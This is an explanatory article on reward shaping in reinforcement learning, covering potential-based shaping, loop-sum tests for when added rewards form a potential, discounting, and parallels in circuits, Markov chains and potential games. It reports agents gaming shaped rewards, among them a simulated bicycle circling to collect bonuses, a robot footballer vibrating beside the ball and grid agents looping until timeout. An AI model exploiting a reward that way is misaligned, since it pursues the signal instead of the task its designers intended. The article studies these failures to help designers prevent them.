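# Loop sums in reward signals, potential-based shaping and hidden incentives

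## What are reward shaping, potentials and loop sums?

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to those that define a task, in the hope that a program will learn the task faster. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Sometimes the extra rewards add up to more than zero around a loop of situations, and the program can then keep collecting them by repeating the loop and never finish the task. Designers can prevent this by basing the extra rewards on a potential, a mathematical idea borrowed from physics, so that they don't accumulate when the program repeats a loop.

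### States, actions and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. This move is called a transition. Transitions can involve chance, so the same action in the same state can lead to different new states. A state has to include everything about the past that affects what can happen next. A task with this property is a Markov decision process (MDP), the formal model that most of the theory is based on.

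*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), uses the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

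A state graph shows each state as a point and each possible transition as an arrow. The robot's graph has two points, for high and low battery. One arrow leads from high to low, for a search that drains the battery, and others lead from low back to high, for a recharge or a rescue. Each point also has arrows to itself, for steps that leave the battery level unchanged. A maze's graph has a point for every square.

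A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each available action. Learning consists in changing the policy so as to raise the return, which is the total reward from some moment onwards. Designers often give later rewards less weight. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, since a reward shrinks by a factor γ for each step of delay:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

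With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 1 there is no discounting and the same rewards add up to infinity, so γ = 1 suits tasks that end, such as a game of chess. Because returns can depend on chance, policies are compared by their expected return, the average over everything that might happen. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. A task with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy and may have several.

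### Why designers add rewards

The base reward is the reward that expresses the intended task, and it is often sparse. In chess, the natural choice is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends. A learner that starts by acting at random may take a very long time to receive any reward that could guide it.

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, explains the remedy through animal training. A trainer who withholds every treat until the dog has fetched the slippers may never hand one over. So the trainer rewards the dog first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and at last for bringing them. The terms of the treat change as the dog improves. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with robots and algorithms, and in the usual formal treatment the designer fixes the extra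 reward in advance. This extra is the shaping reward F. It assigns a number F(s, a, s′) to each transition, where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The agent then trains on the sum

R′ = R + F,

where R is the base reward. The designer hopes that R′ is easier to learn from and that a policy which does well on R′ also does well on R.

Sutton and Barto are wary of reward shaping because they think a reward should convey only what the designer wants done. They would put hints about how to do it elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, might find a way to take them and lose the game.

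### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of shaping gone wrong comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, and the fault lay in the reward. Klassen (2016), in the Toronto lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their diagnosis that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

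To use invented figures, suppose the bonus is one unit for every metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal. If it rides in a circle of radius r, with the goal somewhere outside, each lap takes it 2r metres closer to the goal and then 2r metres back. It earns 2r units for the approach and loses none for the retreat. For circles of the size that Randløv and Alstrøm saw, that comes to between 40 and 100 units a lap. A straight ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 units once and then ends. The circling bicycle matches that total after 10 to 25 laps and can keep going. If later rewards count in full, enough further laps will outweigh any prize for arriving.

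The loop can be much smaller than a bicycle's turning circle. Parr describes a robot footballer whose designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot can end up vibrating beside the ball, touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score.

### Potentials

Klassen illustrates the problem with four states in a line and a goal beyond the right-hand end. Each step in either direction gives a reward of -1, except the last step into the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting. To encourage the agent to move toward the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the three rightward steps before the last one. Each of those steps now gives 2, while a step to the left still gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps right and then back, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

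Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The shaping reward for a transition is then the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A shaping reward of this form is potential-based. The action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so two actions that lead from s to the same s′ receive the same shaping reward. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

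On Klassen's line the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and 9 again at the goal. With γ = 1, a step to the right adds 3 to the reward, as it did under the bonus, but a step to the left now subtracts 3. The table shows the total reward for an agent that starts at the left end and eventually reaches the goal.

| Route to the goal | Base reward | With the bonus for moving right | With the potential |
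|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step right and back first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such round trips first | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Under the bonus, dawdling pays. Under the potential the straight route wins by the same margins as it did under the base reward, because the potential adds exactly 9 to every route. The reason is that the intermediate terms cancel. Along a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a last state s_T, the undiscounted additions are

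[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the version with discounting, in which F contributes γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return over T steps. This amount depends on the route only through its length and its first and last states.

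A potential is useful when it is a fair estimate of how well placed the agent is. In one of the 1999 experiments, as Klassen describes it, the agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a penalty of 1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so a step aimed at the goal makes roughly 0.8 of a step's progress. This suggests dividing the number of squares still to cross by 0.8 and using the negative of the result as the potential. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind, built from distances or from subgoals, can cut learning time substantially.

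Potential-based shaping is also closer to Sutton and Barto's advice than it looks. Parr reports Eric Wiewiora's observation that it has the same effect as using Φ as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value, which is where their textbook recommends putting such hints.

### Loop sums

A closed loop is a route along the arrows of the state graph that ends in the state where it began. Its plain loop sum is the total of the rewards on its transitions, without any discounting. Parr writes down the condition that a shaping reward should meet if it is not to pay for circling. For every closed loop through states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and back to s₁,

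F(s₁, a₁, s₂) + F(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + F(sₙ, aₙ, s₁) = 0.

When γ = 1, potential-based shaping rewards sum to zero around any loop, because the first and last states are the same and Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₁) = 0. When γ is below 1, the terms no longer cancel exactly and the plain loop sum is usually not zero, so a test for zero loop sums must be modified before it can be used on discounted tasks.

A lap that brings the bicycle back to the same place, heading and posture is a closed loop. The invented bonus of one unit per metre gives 2r for the approach and 0 for the retreat, so the lap's plain loop sum is 2r, which is positive. If the researchers had also subtracted one unit for every metre of retreat, the sum would have been 2r − 2r = 0. That corrected bonus is potential-based in the undiscounted case, and its potential is the negative of the distance to the goal.

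The condition applies only to F. Base rewards often have positive loop sums, and rightly so, because the task itself can be a loop. The can-collecting robot's job is to collect cans until its battery is low, recharge and set out again, which is a loop in its state graph.

The word "potential" comes from physics. A walker who climbs a hill and returns to the starting point by any route has gained no net height. The work gravity does on the walker also depends only on the starting and finishing heights, so it is zero over a closed circuit. Physicists call a force with this property conservative. Friction is not conservative, because it opposes the walker's motion in both directions and a longer circuit takes more energy than a short one. Jenner and colleagues develop this analogy into a formal theory, in which the potential corresponds to height and potential-based shaping to the slope between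 neighbouring points. The bicycle's bonus, which has no counterpart on a real hill, is like giving the walker a coin for every metre climbed and taking none back on the way down.

### Zero loop sums and unchanged best policies

Summing to zero around every loop and leaving the optimal policies unchanged are different properties of a shaping reward, and even in tiny examples a reward can have one without the other. They are easy to confuse because Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping always preserves the optimal policies and that any other added reward can spoil them in some environment.

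Doubling every reward that the can-collecting robot receives makes the addition F a copy of the base reward. The sum of F around the search-and-recharge loop is then positive, but the ranking of policies stays the same because every return has also doubled. A bonus can also change the best choice where there is no loop. Suppose an agent is at a fork with two one-way exits, worth 10 and 8, each of which ends the task. A bonus of 5 on the second exit makes it worth 13, so it becomes the best choice. Loop sums can't detect this change because the agent has no route back to the fork, so the graph has no loop.

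The arrows of the state graph and the numbers on them determine whether a reward change has zero loop sums. Whether the change keeps the best policies also depends on how the task ends, the discount factor, and which transitions the agent can cause through its choices.

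## If every loop sums to zero, is the reward change a potential difference?

When γ = 1, reward changes derived from a potential sum to zero around every loop. Many designers instead start with hand-picked bonuses and penalties and want to know whether any potential would produce the same numbers. In an undiscounted task, one does exactly when every loop sums to zero, including loops that cross some arrows backwards. Discounting complicates the test, so γ = 1 from here on.

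### Loops with backward steps

Suppose a start state has two one-way routes to a goal, one through a state called Left and the other through a state called Right. The shaping reward F is 3 on the arrow from the start to Right and 0 on the other three arrows. The agent can never return to a state it has left, so the graph has no loops along its arrows, and Parr's condition that F should sum to zero around every such loop holds trivially.

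Yet no potential produces this F. If one did, the shaping rewards along each route would add up to Φ(goal) − Φ(start), but they add up to 0 on the left and 3 on the right. The bonus can also lead the agent to take a route with a lower base reward. If the base rewards come to 10 on the left and 8 on the right, the totals after shaping are 10 and 11, so the agent's best route switches from left to right.

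A signed loop reveals the problem. It is a closed loop that may cross arrows in either direction, and its sum includes +F for each forward crossing and −F for each backward one. Going out through Right and back through Left gives

3 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 3.

The agent can't make this trip, because half of it runs against the arrows. The sum is still informative because it equals the shaping total on the right-hand route minus the total on the left-hand one. A sum of zero would mean that the shaping favours neither route.

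The result of a loop check can depend on whether the task has one end state or several. In the earlier fork, two one-way exits are worth 10 and 8, and the poorer exit carries a bonus of 5. If the exits lead to two separate end states, the graph has three states, two arrows and no loop of any kind. The bonus is then a potential difference, with a potential of 5 at the poorer exit and 0 elsewhere, but it still changes the best choice. Klassen rules this out for undiscounted tasks by requiring a single end state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more. If both exits lead to that state, the signed loop out by the poorer exit and back by the better one sums to 5 − 0 = 5. A designer should therefore merge all the end states before checking loops.

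### Building the potential

When γ = 1, a shaping reward F has the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) if and only if its sum around every signed loop is zero.

If the reward change is a potential difference, it sums to zero around every signed loop, by the same cancellation that makes potential-based shaping work on ordinary routes. Crossing an arrow from s to s′ backward starts at s′, ends at s and adds −[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)], which is Φ(s) − Φ(s′). Crossings in either direction therefore add the potential where they end minus the potential where they start, so the terms cancel around the loop.

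For the other half, suppose that every signed loop sums to zero. We need to find a Φ that fits every arrow. Pick any state as the root, and pick a spanning tree, which is a set of arrows that, ignoring their directions, connects all the states without forming a loop. Exactly one path in the tree leads from the root to each state. Define Φ(s) as the signed total of F along the path from the root to s, so the root has potential 0. If the graph has separate pieces with no arrows between them, each piece gets its own root and tree.

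For a tree arrow from s to s′, the path to one end is the path to the other end plus this arrow. If the path reaches s first, it crosses the arrow forwards, so Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + F(s, a, s′). If it reaches s′ first, it crosses the arrow backwards, so Φ(s) = Φ(s′) − F(s, a, s′). Both equations rearrange to F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

That leaves the arrows outside the tree. For such an arrow from s to s′, walk from the root to s through the tree, cross the arrow, and walk back from s′ to the root through the tree. This is a signed loop, and its sum is

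Φ(s) + F(s, a, s′) − Φ(s′).

The two tree paths may share a stretch near the root, but the walk crosses that stretch once in each direction, so its contributions cancel. This leaves a single loop made of the new arrow and the tree path between its ends. The loop sums to zero by assumption, so again F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The formula now holds for every arrow, which completes the proof.

Jenner and colleagues also define the potential through totals along paths from a root, but for discounted rewards. Their paths have to follow the arrows, so the agent must be able to reach every other state from the root. Without discounting, a path can cross an arrow backwards by changing the sign of that arrow's contribution to the total, so any state can serve as the root.

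The potential is unique apart from a constant. If Φ and Ψ both fit F, then Φ − Ψ has the same value at the two ends of every arrow, and hence at all the states of a connected piece. The designer can choose this constant, which is useful in tasks that end. Klassen sets the potential of the end state to 0 when γ = 1, and the best expected return from each state s then changes by −Φ(s). On Klassen's line of four states, subtracting 9 from every potential makes the goal's potential 0 and the left end's −9, which matches the rise of 9 in the best return from the left end.

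### How many loops to check

A graph can contain an enormous number of loops, but the proof used only one for each arrow outside the tree. *Implicit Linear Algebra and its Applications* (2016) gives the count for a connected graph, under the name of fundamental circuits. A tree on n states has n − 1 arrows, and each further arrow closes exactly one loop. For a graph in several pieces, the number of independent loops is

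transitions − states + connected pieces.

The number of conditions F has to meet is also the number of free values in a shaping reward minus the number in a potential. A shaping reward has one free value for each transition. A potential has one for each state, less one for each connected piece of the graph, because adding a constant throughout a piece doesn't change the differences. In a linear algebra handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, these differences are written as e = Ax, where x lists the potentials and each row of the matrix A subtracts one node's potential from another's. A textbook chapter from MIT gives an example with four nodes and six edges, where only three rows of the matrix are independent. The differences along three independent edges determine the potentials up to a constant, and each of the other three edges closes a loop.

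In an example with five states, the agent can start in A or E, the goal is D, and B and C lie in between. The agent can move both ways between A and B, but every other transition is one-way.

| Arrow | A → B | B → A | A → C | B → D | C → D | E → B | E → C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | −2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The graph has 7 transitions, 5 states and 1 connected piece, so it has 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 independent loops. Let the tree have root A and transitions A → B, A → C, B → D and E → B. The tree paths give Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 2, Φ(C) = 5 and Φ(D) = 2 + 4 = 6. The path to E crosses E → B backwards, so Φ(E) = 2 − (−3) = 5. Each of the three transitions outside the tree closes one loop.

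| Arrow outside the tree | Signed loop from A | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| B → A | A → B → A | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C → D | A → C → D, then back over B → D and A → B | 5 + 1 − 4 − 2 = 0 |
| E → C | A → B, back over E → B, forward over E → C, back over A → C | 2 + 3 + 0 − 5 = 0 |

All three sums are zero, so F is a potential difference, and the potentials fit all seven arrows. On E → C, for instance, Φ(C) − Φ(E) = 5 − 5 = 0. If the designer wants the goal to have potential 0, subtracting 6 from every potential gives A, B, C, D and E the values −6, −4, −1, 0 and −1.

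If the shaping reward on C → D is raised from 1 to 4, the loop through C → D sums to 3 and the other two still sum to zero. Only A → B → A follows the arrows all the way round, so a designer who checked only loops of that kind would miss the change.

The three sums also determine the sum around every other signed loop. Subtracting Φ(s′) − Φ(s) from F on every arrow leaves zero on the tree and the loop sum on each arrow outside it. The subtracted part sums to zero around any loop. So to find the sum around a signed loop, we multiply the loop sum of each arrow outside the tree by the number of forward crossings minus backward crossings, then add the results. After the change to C → D, the loop from E through C to D and back through B crosses E → C and C → D once each, which gives 0 + 3 = 3. Adding the shaping rewards directly also gives 0 + 4 − 4 + 3 = 3.

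A non-zero loop sum doesn't show which arrow has the wrong reward. With the tree above, the misfit of 3 is on C → D. If the tree uses C → D instead of B → D, the potential of D becomes 5 + 4 = 9, and B → D has a misfit of −3. The loop sum measures the difference between the total rewards along two routes, and changing the reward on either route can remove it.

A cycle basis is a minimal set of loops from which all the others can be built. In *Cycle Invariant Positional Encoding for Graph Representation Learning*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2023) use cycle bases to help neural networks recognise rings in graphs, such as the benzene rings in molecules. The loops in a basis don't have to come from a tree, and short ones are often easier to inspect. An open grid of 10 by 10 squares has 180 pairs of neighbours. One arrow in each direction gives 360 transitions, and so 360 − 100 + 1 = 261 independent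 loops. The 180 there-and-back trips and the 81 small circuits around four squares make a complete set. If a block of squares were missing, the set would also need a larger loop around the gap.

### When the agent can always get back

Backward steps are unnecessary if the agent can travel from every state to every other. Suppose that every ordinary closed loop, one that follows the arrows, sums to zero, and take an arrow from s to s′ with shaping reward f. Some route along the arrows leads from s′ back to s, and the arrow followed by this route is an ordinary loop. Its sum is zero, so the return route totals −f, which is what crossing the arrow backward would contribute.

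We can therefore replace each backward crossing in a signed loop with a return route that has the same total. This gives a closed route that follows the arrows throughout. If the route passes through some states more than once, it splits into shorter ordinary loops, all of which sum to zero. So the original signed loop also sums to zero, and F is a potential difference. Parr's condition is therefore enough in a maze with no one-way doors and no end state.

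Most undiscounted tasks have an end state, and Klassen's conditions require one. The agent can't leave the end state, so these tasks fail the condition as they stand. One remedy is to add an imaginary restart arrow from the end state to the start, with a shaping reward c. If the agent can reach every state from the start and can reach the end from every state, the restart arrow lets it get from any state to any other, and ordinary loops are enough again. A complete run from start to end becomes a loop whose sum is c plus the run's shaping total. These loops can all sum to zero only if every complete run has the same shaping total, −c. In the example with Left and Right, one run would need c = 0 and the other c = −3, so no value works.

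This gives a test that needs no backward steps. In a task with one start and one end that meets these conditions, F is a potential difference exactly when every complete run collects the same total shaping reward, whatever path the agent takes. Loops need no separate check, because a run with a loop must collect the same total as the same run without it.

### Different actions between the same two states

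If actions a and b can both lead from s to the same next state s′, the graph has two arrows from s to s′. Going forward along the first and back along the second makes a signed loop with sum F(s, a, s′) − F(s, b, s′). This sum must be zero for F to be a potential difference, so both arrows must have the same shaping reward. Jenner and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating the two arrows as two routes of length one with the same start and end.

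This rules out bonuses for the choice of action itself. In Klassen's grid world, moves can slip, so an agent that tries to go north may end up one square to the east, just as if it had tried to go east. Adding a point for trying to go north breaks the condition, even though the two attempts end on the same square. Adding a point for actually moving north and subtracting one for moving south would satisfy it.

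An arrow from a state to itself is a loop, so its shaping reward F must be zero. This applies to four of the seven arrows in the can-collecting robot's two-state graph. The arrow for a search that drains the battery can have any shaping reward d. The recharge and the rescue both lead from low to high, so both must have −d. The designer has seven numbers to fill in, but the 7 − 2 + 1 = 6 independent loops leave only one free choice, the difference in potential between a high and a low battery. An extra penalty for a rescue, with nothing added for a recharge, is not a potential difference because the two shaping rewards must be equal.

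### Circuits, Markov chains and games

The theorem is older than reinforcement learning, and other fields use it under other names. *Homology, equilibrium, and conservation laws I* (2019) states it in the language of topology and applies it to electrical networks, where it becomes Kirchhoff's voltage law, by which the voltage drops around any loop of a circuit sum to zero. *Implicit Linear Algebra and Basic Circuit Theory* (2020) uses the same sign rule as for signed loops, counting a voltage as positive if its branch points with the loop and negative if it points against it. The directions are only labels for the calculation, so the law also applies to a triangle whose arrows don't all point the same way round.

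Engineers can solve a circuit from either side of the theorem, using potentials or loops, as *Network analysis of memristive device circuits* (2024) describes. In the node method, they fix one node's potential as the ground, which corresponds to choosing a root, and solve for the others. In the loop method, they pick a spanning tree and work with the loops that the remaining branches close. Circuits also have a counterpart to the freedom to add a potential difference. *Matrix-tree theorem for cohomological electrical networks* (2026) notes that the currents depend on the batteries only through their total voltage around each loop, so moving voltage between branches changes no current if the loop totals stay the same.

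In probability theory the sums become products. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A chain in its long-run equilibrium is reversible if a recording of it would look statistically the same played backwards. Kolmogorov's criterion tests for this by multiplying the transition probabilities around each loop, once in each direction, and comparing the products. Lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, derive the condition for three states x, y and z:

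P(x→y) P(y→z) P(z→x) = P(x→z) P(z→y) P(y→x).

If F for a move from x to y is the logarithm of P(x→y)/P(y→x), Kolmogorov's criterion requires F to sum to zero around every loop. When it does, the potential of a state is the logarithm of its long-run probability. *Markovian Queues and Stochastic Networks*, lecture slides from the University of Twente, calculates that probability by multiplying the probability of any one state by the ratios of forward to backward rates along any path from it to the state of interest. This is the tree construction again, with multiplication in place of addition. If a three-state chain moves clockwise with probability 2/3 and anticlockwise with probability 1/3, a recording of it played backwards would circle mostly anticlockwise. The chain fails the criterion because the products of its probabilities around the loop are 8/27 clockwise and 1/27 anticlockwise.

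In a potential game, a single function summarises the incentives of all the players. Whenever one player alone changes strategy, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Monderer and Shapley published a closed-path test for such games in 1996. Each state is a combination of strategies, each arrow is a change of strategy by one player, and the number on the arrow is that player's gain. A game has a potential exactly when the gains sum to zero around every closed path (Yildiz 2024, *Potential Games*, MIT lecture slides). For games, it is enough to check closed paths of four steps.

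Matching pennies fails this test. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Whoever is losing can turn over their own coin and go from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, which makes the other player the loser. After four such turns, both coins are back as they started and the gains sum to 8, not zero, so the game has no potential.

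## How does discounting alter the loop test?

When γ is below 1, a designer who applied the undiscounted loop test would reject potential-based shaping that does no harm. Take three states with potentials Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = 20, the loop A → B → C → A, and γ = 0.9. The shaping rewards γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are

- A → B: 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- B → C: 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8
- C → A: 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20

The plain loop sum is 9 + 8 − 20 = −3. Each state contributes γ times its potential when the agent arrives and minus its full potential when the agent leaves, so the sum equals −(1 − γ) times the total of the potentials on the loop, here −0.1 × 30.

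The discounted loop sum gives each later step a further factor γ, so it depends on where the agent starts.

| Start | Discounted loop sum | Potential of the start |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × (−20) = 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 + 0.9 × (−20) + 0.81 × 9 = −2.71 | 10 |
| C | −20 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 8 = −5.42 | 20 |

The discounted total over any route of n steps is γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). A loop starts and ends at the same state s, so its discounted sum is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s). With n = 3 and γ = 0.9, the factor 1 − γⁿ is 0.271, which gives the sums in the table.

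### Loops that pay without being profitable

If the potentials are negative, every lap earns a positive amount. Lowering all three potentials by 30 makes them −30, −20 and −10, and raises each shaping reward by 3, to 12, 11 and −17. A lap from A now has a discounted sum of 8.13. This looks like the bicycle's problem again, but it isn't. An agent that repeats a loop with discounted sum D for ever collects

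D + γⁿD + γ²ⁿD + … = D/(1 − γⁿ),

which here is 8.13/0.271 = 30. Every other endless route from A also collects 30 in shaping rewards, because the total is always −Φ(A). The loop pays out in instalments what the agent would have received anyway.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common statement that a cycle generates no shaping reward. Transitions around a cycle can carry non-zero, even positive, shaping rewards, and the theory guarantees only that looping gives no advantage over other behaviour. Wiewiora (2003) writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle yields a "net benefit", which is correct if "net" means compared with the alternatives, but not if it means that no lap has a positive sum.

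The sign of a single shaping reward also doesn't reliably show whether the agent has moved to a better state. With γ = 0.9, a step from a potential of 10 to one of 11 earns 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, even though the new state is better. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when potentials are positive, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative reward. When potentials are negative, a small step to a worse state earns a positive reward.

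Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained 160 agents with γ = 0.99 to cross small grids while seeing only nearby squares. One of their reward schemes, like the bicycle's, gives a bonus only for progress towards the goal. In six actions, an agent can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again, earning up to 0.118. Repeating this loop for ever earns up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

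Most agents trained with potential-based shaping learned, but some did not. In one set of ten runs, the potential was minus the shortest-path distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start, so an agent standing still at the start earned 0.01 per step. Three agents never learned and went in loops until the time limit. Their timed-out episodes collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still was the cause, so they raised the potential by 1, which turned the reward into a penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, whereas all ten trained without shaping had succeeded. The positive undiscounted loop sums therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

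### Comparing the loops through a state

The formula for an endlessly repeated loop leads to the correct test. If F is potential-based, then for every loop of n steps through s,

(discounted loop sum from s)/(1 − γⁿ) = −Φ(s).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the loop, so all loops through s must give the same value, whatever their length, and that value need not be zero.

Suppose the example with potentials 0, 10 and 20 also has an arrow B → A. The correct shaping reward for this arrow is 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Starting from B, the short loop B → A → B has a discounted sum of −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, so repeating it forever is worth −1.9/(1 − 0.81) = −10. The long loop is worth the same, −2.71/0.271 = −10. If a designer instead sets the reward on B → A to −9 to make the short loop's plain sum zero, repeating that loop from B is worth (−9 + 8.1)/0.19, or about −4.74, while the long loop is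 still worth −10. Making the plain sum zero therefore favours shuttling between A and B by about 5.26 units.

The test is also sufficient if the agent can travel from every state to every other. Suppose all the loops through each state s give the same value, and call it V(s). Take any arrow from s to s′ with shaping reward f. Some route leads from s′ back to s, and together with the arrow it forms a loop through both states. Repeating this loop for ever from s means crossing the arrow once and then repeating the same loop for ever from s′, one step later. Hence

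V(s) = f + γV(s′).

Setting Φ(s) = −V(s) turns this into f = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The argument applies to every arrow, so F is potential-based. The route back can always be a shortest one, so we only need to check loops that visit no state twice.

Discounting also removes the freedom to add a constant to the potential. If two potentials give the same shaping rewards, their difference Δ satisfies γΔ(s′) = Δ(s) on every arrow. Following a loop of n steps gives Δ(s) = γⁿΔ(s), which is possible only if Δ(s) = 0. Jenner and colleagues use this argument to show that the potential is unique when every state lies on a loop. A potential then has one free value for each state, and the number of conditions on F is

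transitions − states,

one fewer than in a connected undiscounted graph. The loop A → B → C → A on its own has three transitions and three states, so it imposes no condition at all, and any three numbers on its arrows come from some potential. An agent with only one route has no choice that the rewards could distort. Adding B → A creates a choice at B, and with it one condition.

### One-way transitions and conservative rewards

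With discounting, the loop test still misses some incentives when the agent can't return to a state it has left. In the earlier task, the route through Right has a bonus of 3 and the route through Left has none. Adding an arrow from the goal to itself, with a reward of 0, makes every route endless. That arrow is the only loop, so the test has no other loop to compare it with and misses the bonus.

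Signed loops caught this error in the undiscounted case. Jenner and colleagues compare endless routes instead. They call a reward conservative if any two infinite routes from the same state have the same discounted total. Their Proposition 2 links this to potentials in both directions, for γ < 1, bounded rewards and a graph in which every state has at least one way out:

- If Φ is bounded, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is conservative, and its total along every infinite route from s is −Φ(s).
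- If a reward is conservative, it equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some bounded Φ.

The proof of the second statement follows the loop proof but uses infinite routes instead of repeated loops. Let Φ(s) be minus the discounted total reward along any infinite route from s. Every such route gives the same total, so for an arrow from s to s′ we can choose a route that starts with that arrow. Its total is the reward on the arrow plus γ times the total from s′, so the reward on the arrow is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential form. If every reward is at most C in absolute value, Φ is at most C/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

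The infinite routes can't all be listed, but in a finite graph it is enough to check those that enter a loop and repeat it forever. If an agent can choose its arrows freely, some rule that fixes one arrow for each state earns the highest possible total, and another such rule earns the lowest. Following any such rule eventually leads into a repeating loop. If all the looping routes from a state have the same total, the highest and lowest totals are equal, so every other route from that state has that total too. In the example with Left and Right, the routes to check are the two that reach the goal and stay there. Jenner and colleagues also define a more local check, the curl, which compares two-step routes.

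The word "bounded" in the proposition matters only when there are infinitely many states. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, the states are the integers, and an agent starting at 0 can move outwards in either direction but never back. Suppose the first step to the right gives a reward of 1, every other reward is 0, and γ = 0.9. These rewards fit a potential that is 0 at the start and everywhere on the left, 1/0.9 at the first state on the right, 1/0.81 at the second, and so on. On the right, the potential grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays at 1. Going right therefore earns 1 more than going left, which can change the agent's best choice even though the reward has the potential-based form. With finitely many states, every potential is bounded, so this can't happen.

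The same example shows why Jenner and colleagues don't rely on comparing finite routes. They call a reward finitely conservative if any two finite routes with the same start, end and length have the same discounted total. On the integers only one route leads to each state, so every reward meets this condition. The condition is more useful if some state s₀ leads to all the others and has an arrow to itself. The agent can then wait at s₀ before setting out, so that a shorter route takes as many steps as a longer one and the two can be compared. Then a finitely conservative reward always comes from a potential. The potential is bounded if the agent can reach every state from s₀ within some fixed number of steps.

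### A constant bonus for every step

The simplest reward change adds the same number c to every transition. A loop of n steps then has a plain sum of nc, so any nonzero bonus fails the undiscounted test. Whether the bonus does harm depends on how the designer measures returns and whether the task ends.

When rewards are discounted and the task never ends, the bonus is potential-based, with the same potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, because γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c. Every endless route gains c/(1 − γ). For the same reason, the three shaping rewards at the start of the section all rose by 3 when their potentials fell by 30. As γ approaches 1, the magnitude of the required potential grows without limit, and at γ = 1 no such potential exists.

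In some endless tasks without discounting, the designer ranks policies by their long-run average reward per step. A constant bonus of c per step raises every average by c, so the ranking stays the same. This bonus has the same mean per step around every loop in the state graph, and in general that is the right test of an added reward in this setting. If the agent can get from every state to every other and the added reward has mean m around every loop, subtracting m from each transition leaves loops that sum to zero. The undiscounted theorem then gives F = m + Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a long run, the potential contributes only the difference between its last and first values, so its contribution per step approaches zero.

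The equal-means test is also the limit of the discounted test as γ approaches 1, because a loop's value D/(1 − γⁿ), multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches the loop's mean reward.

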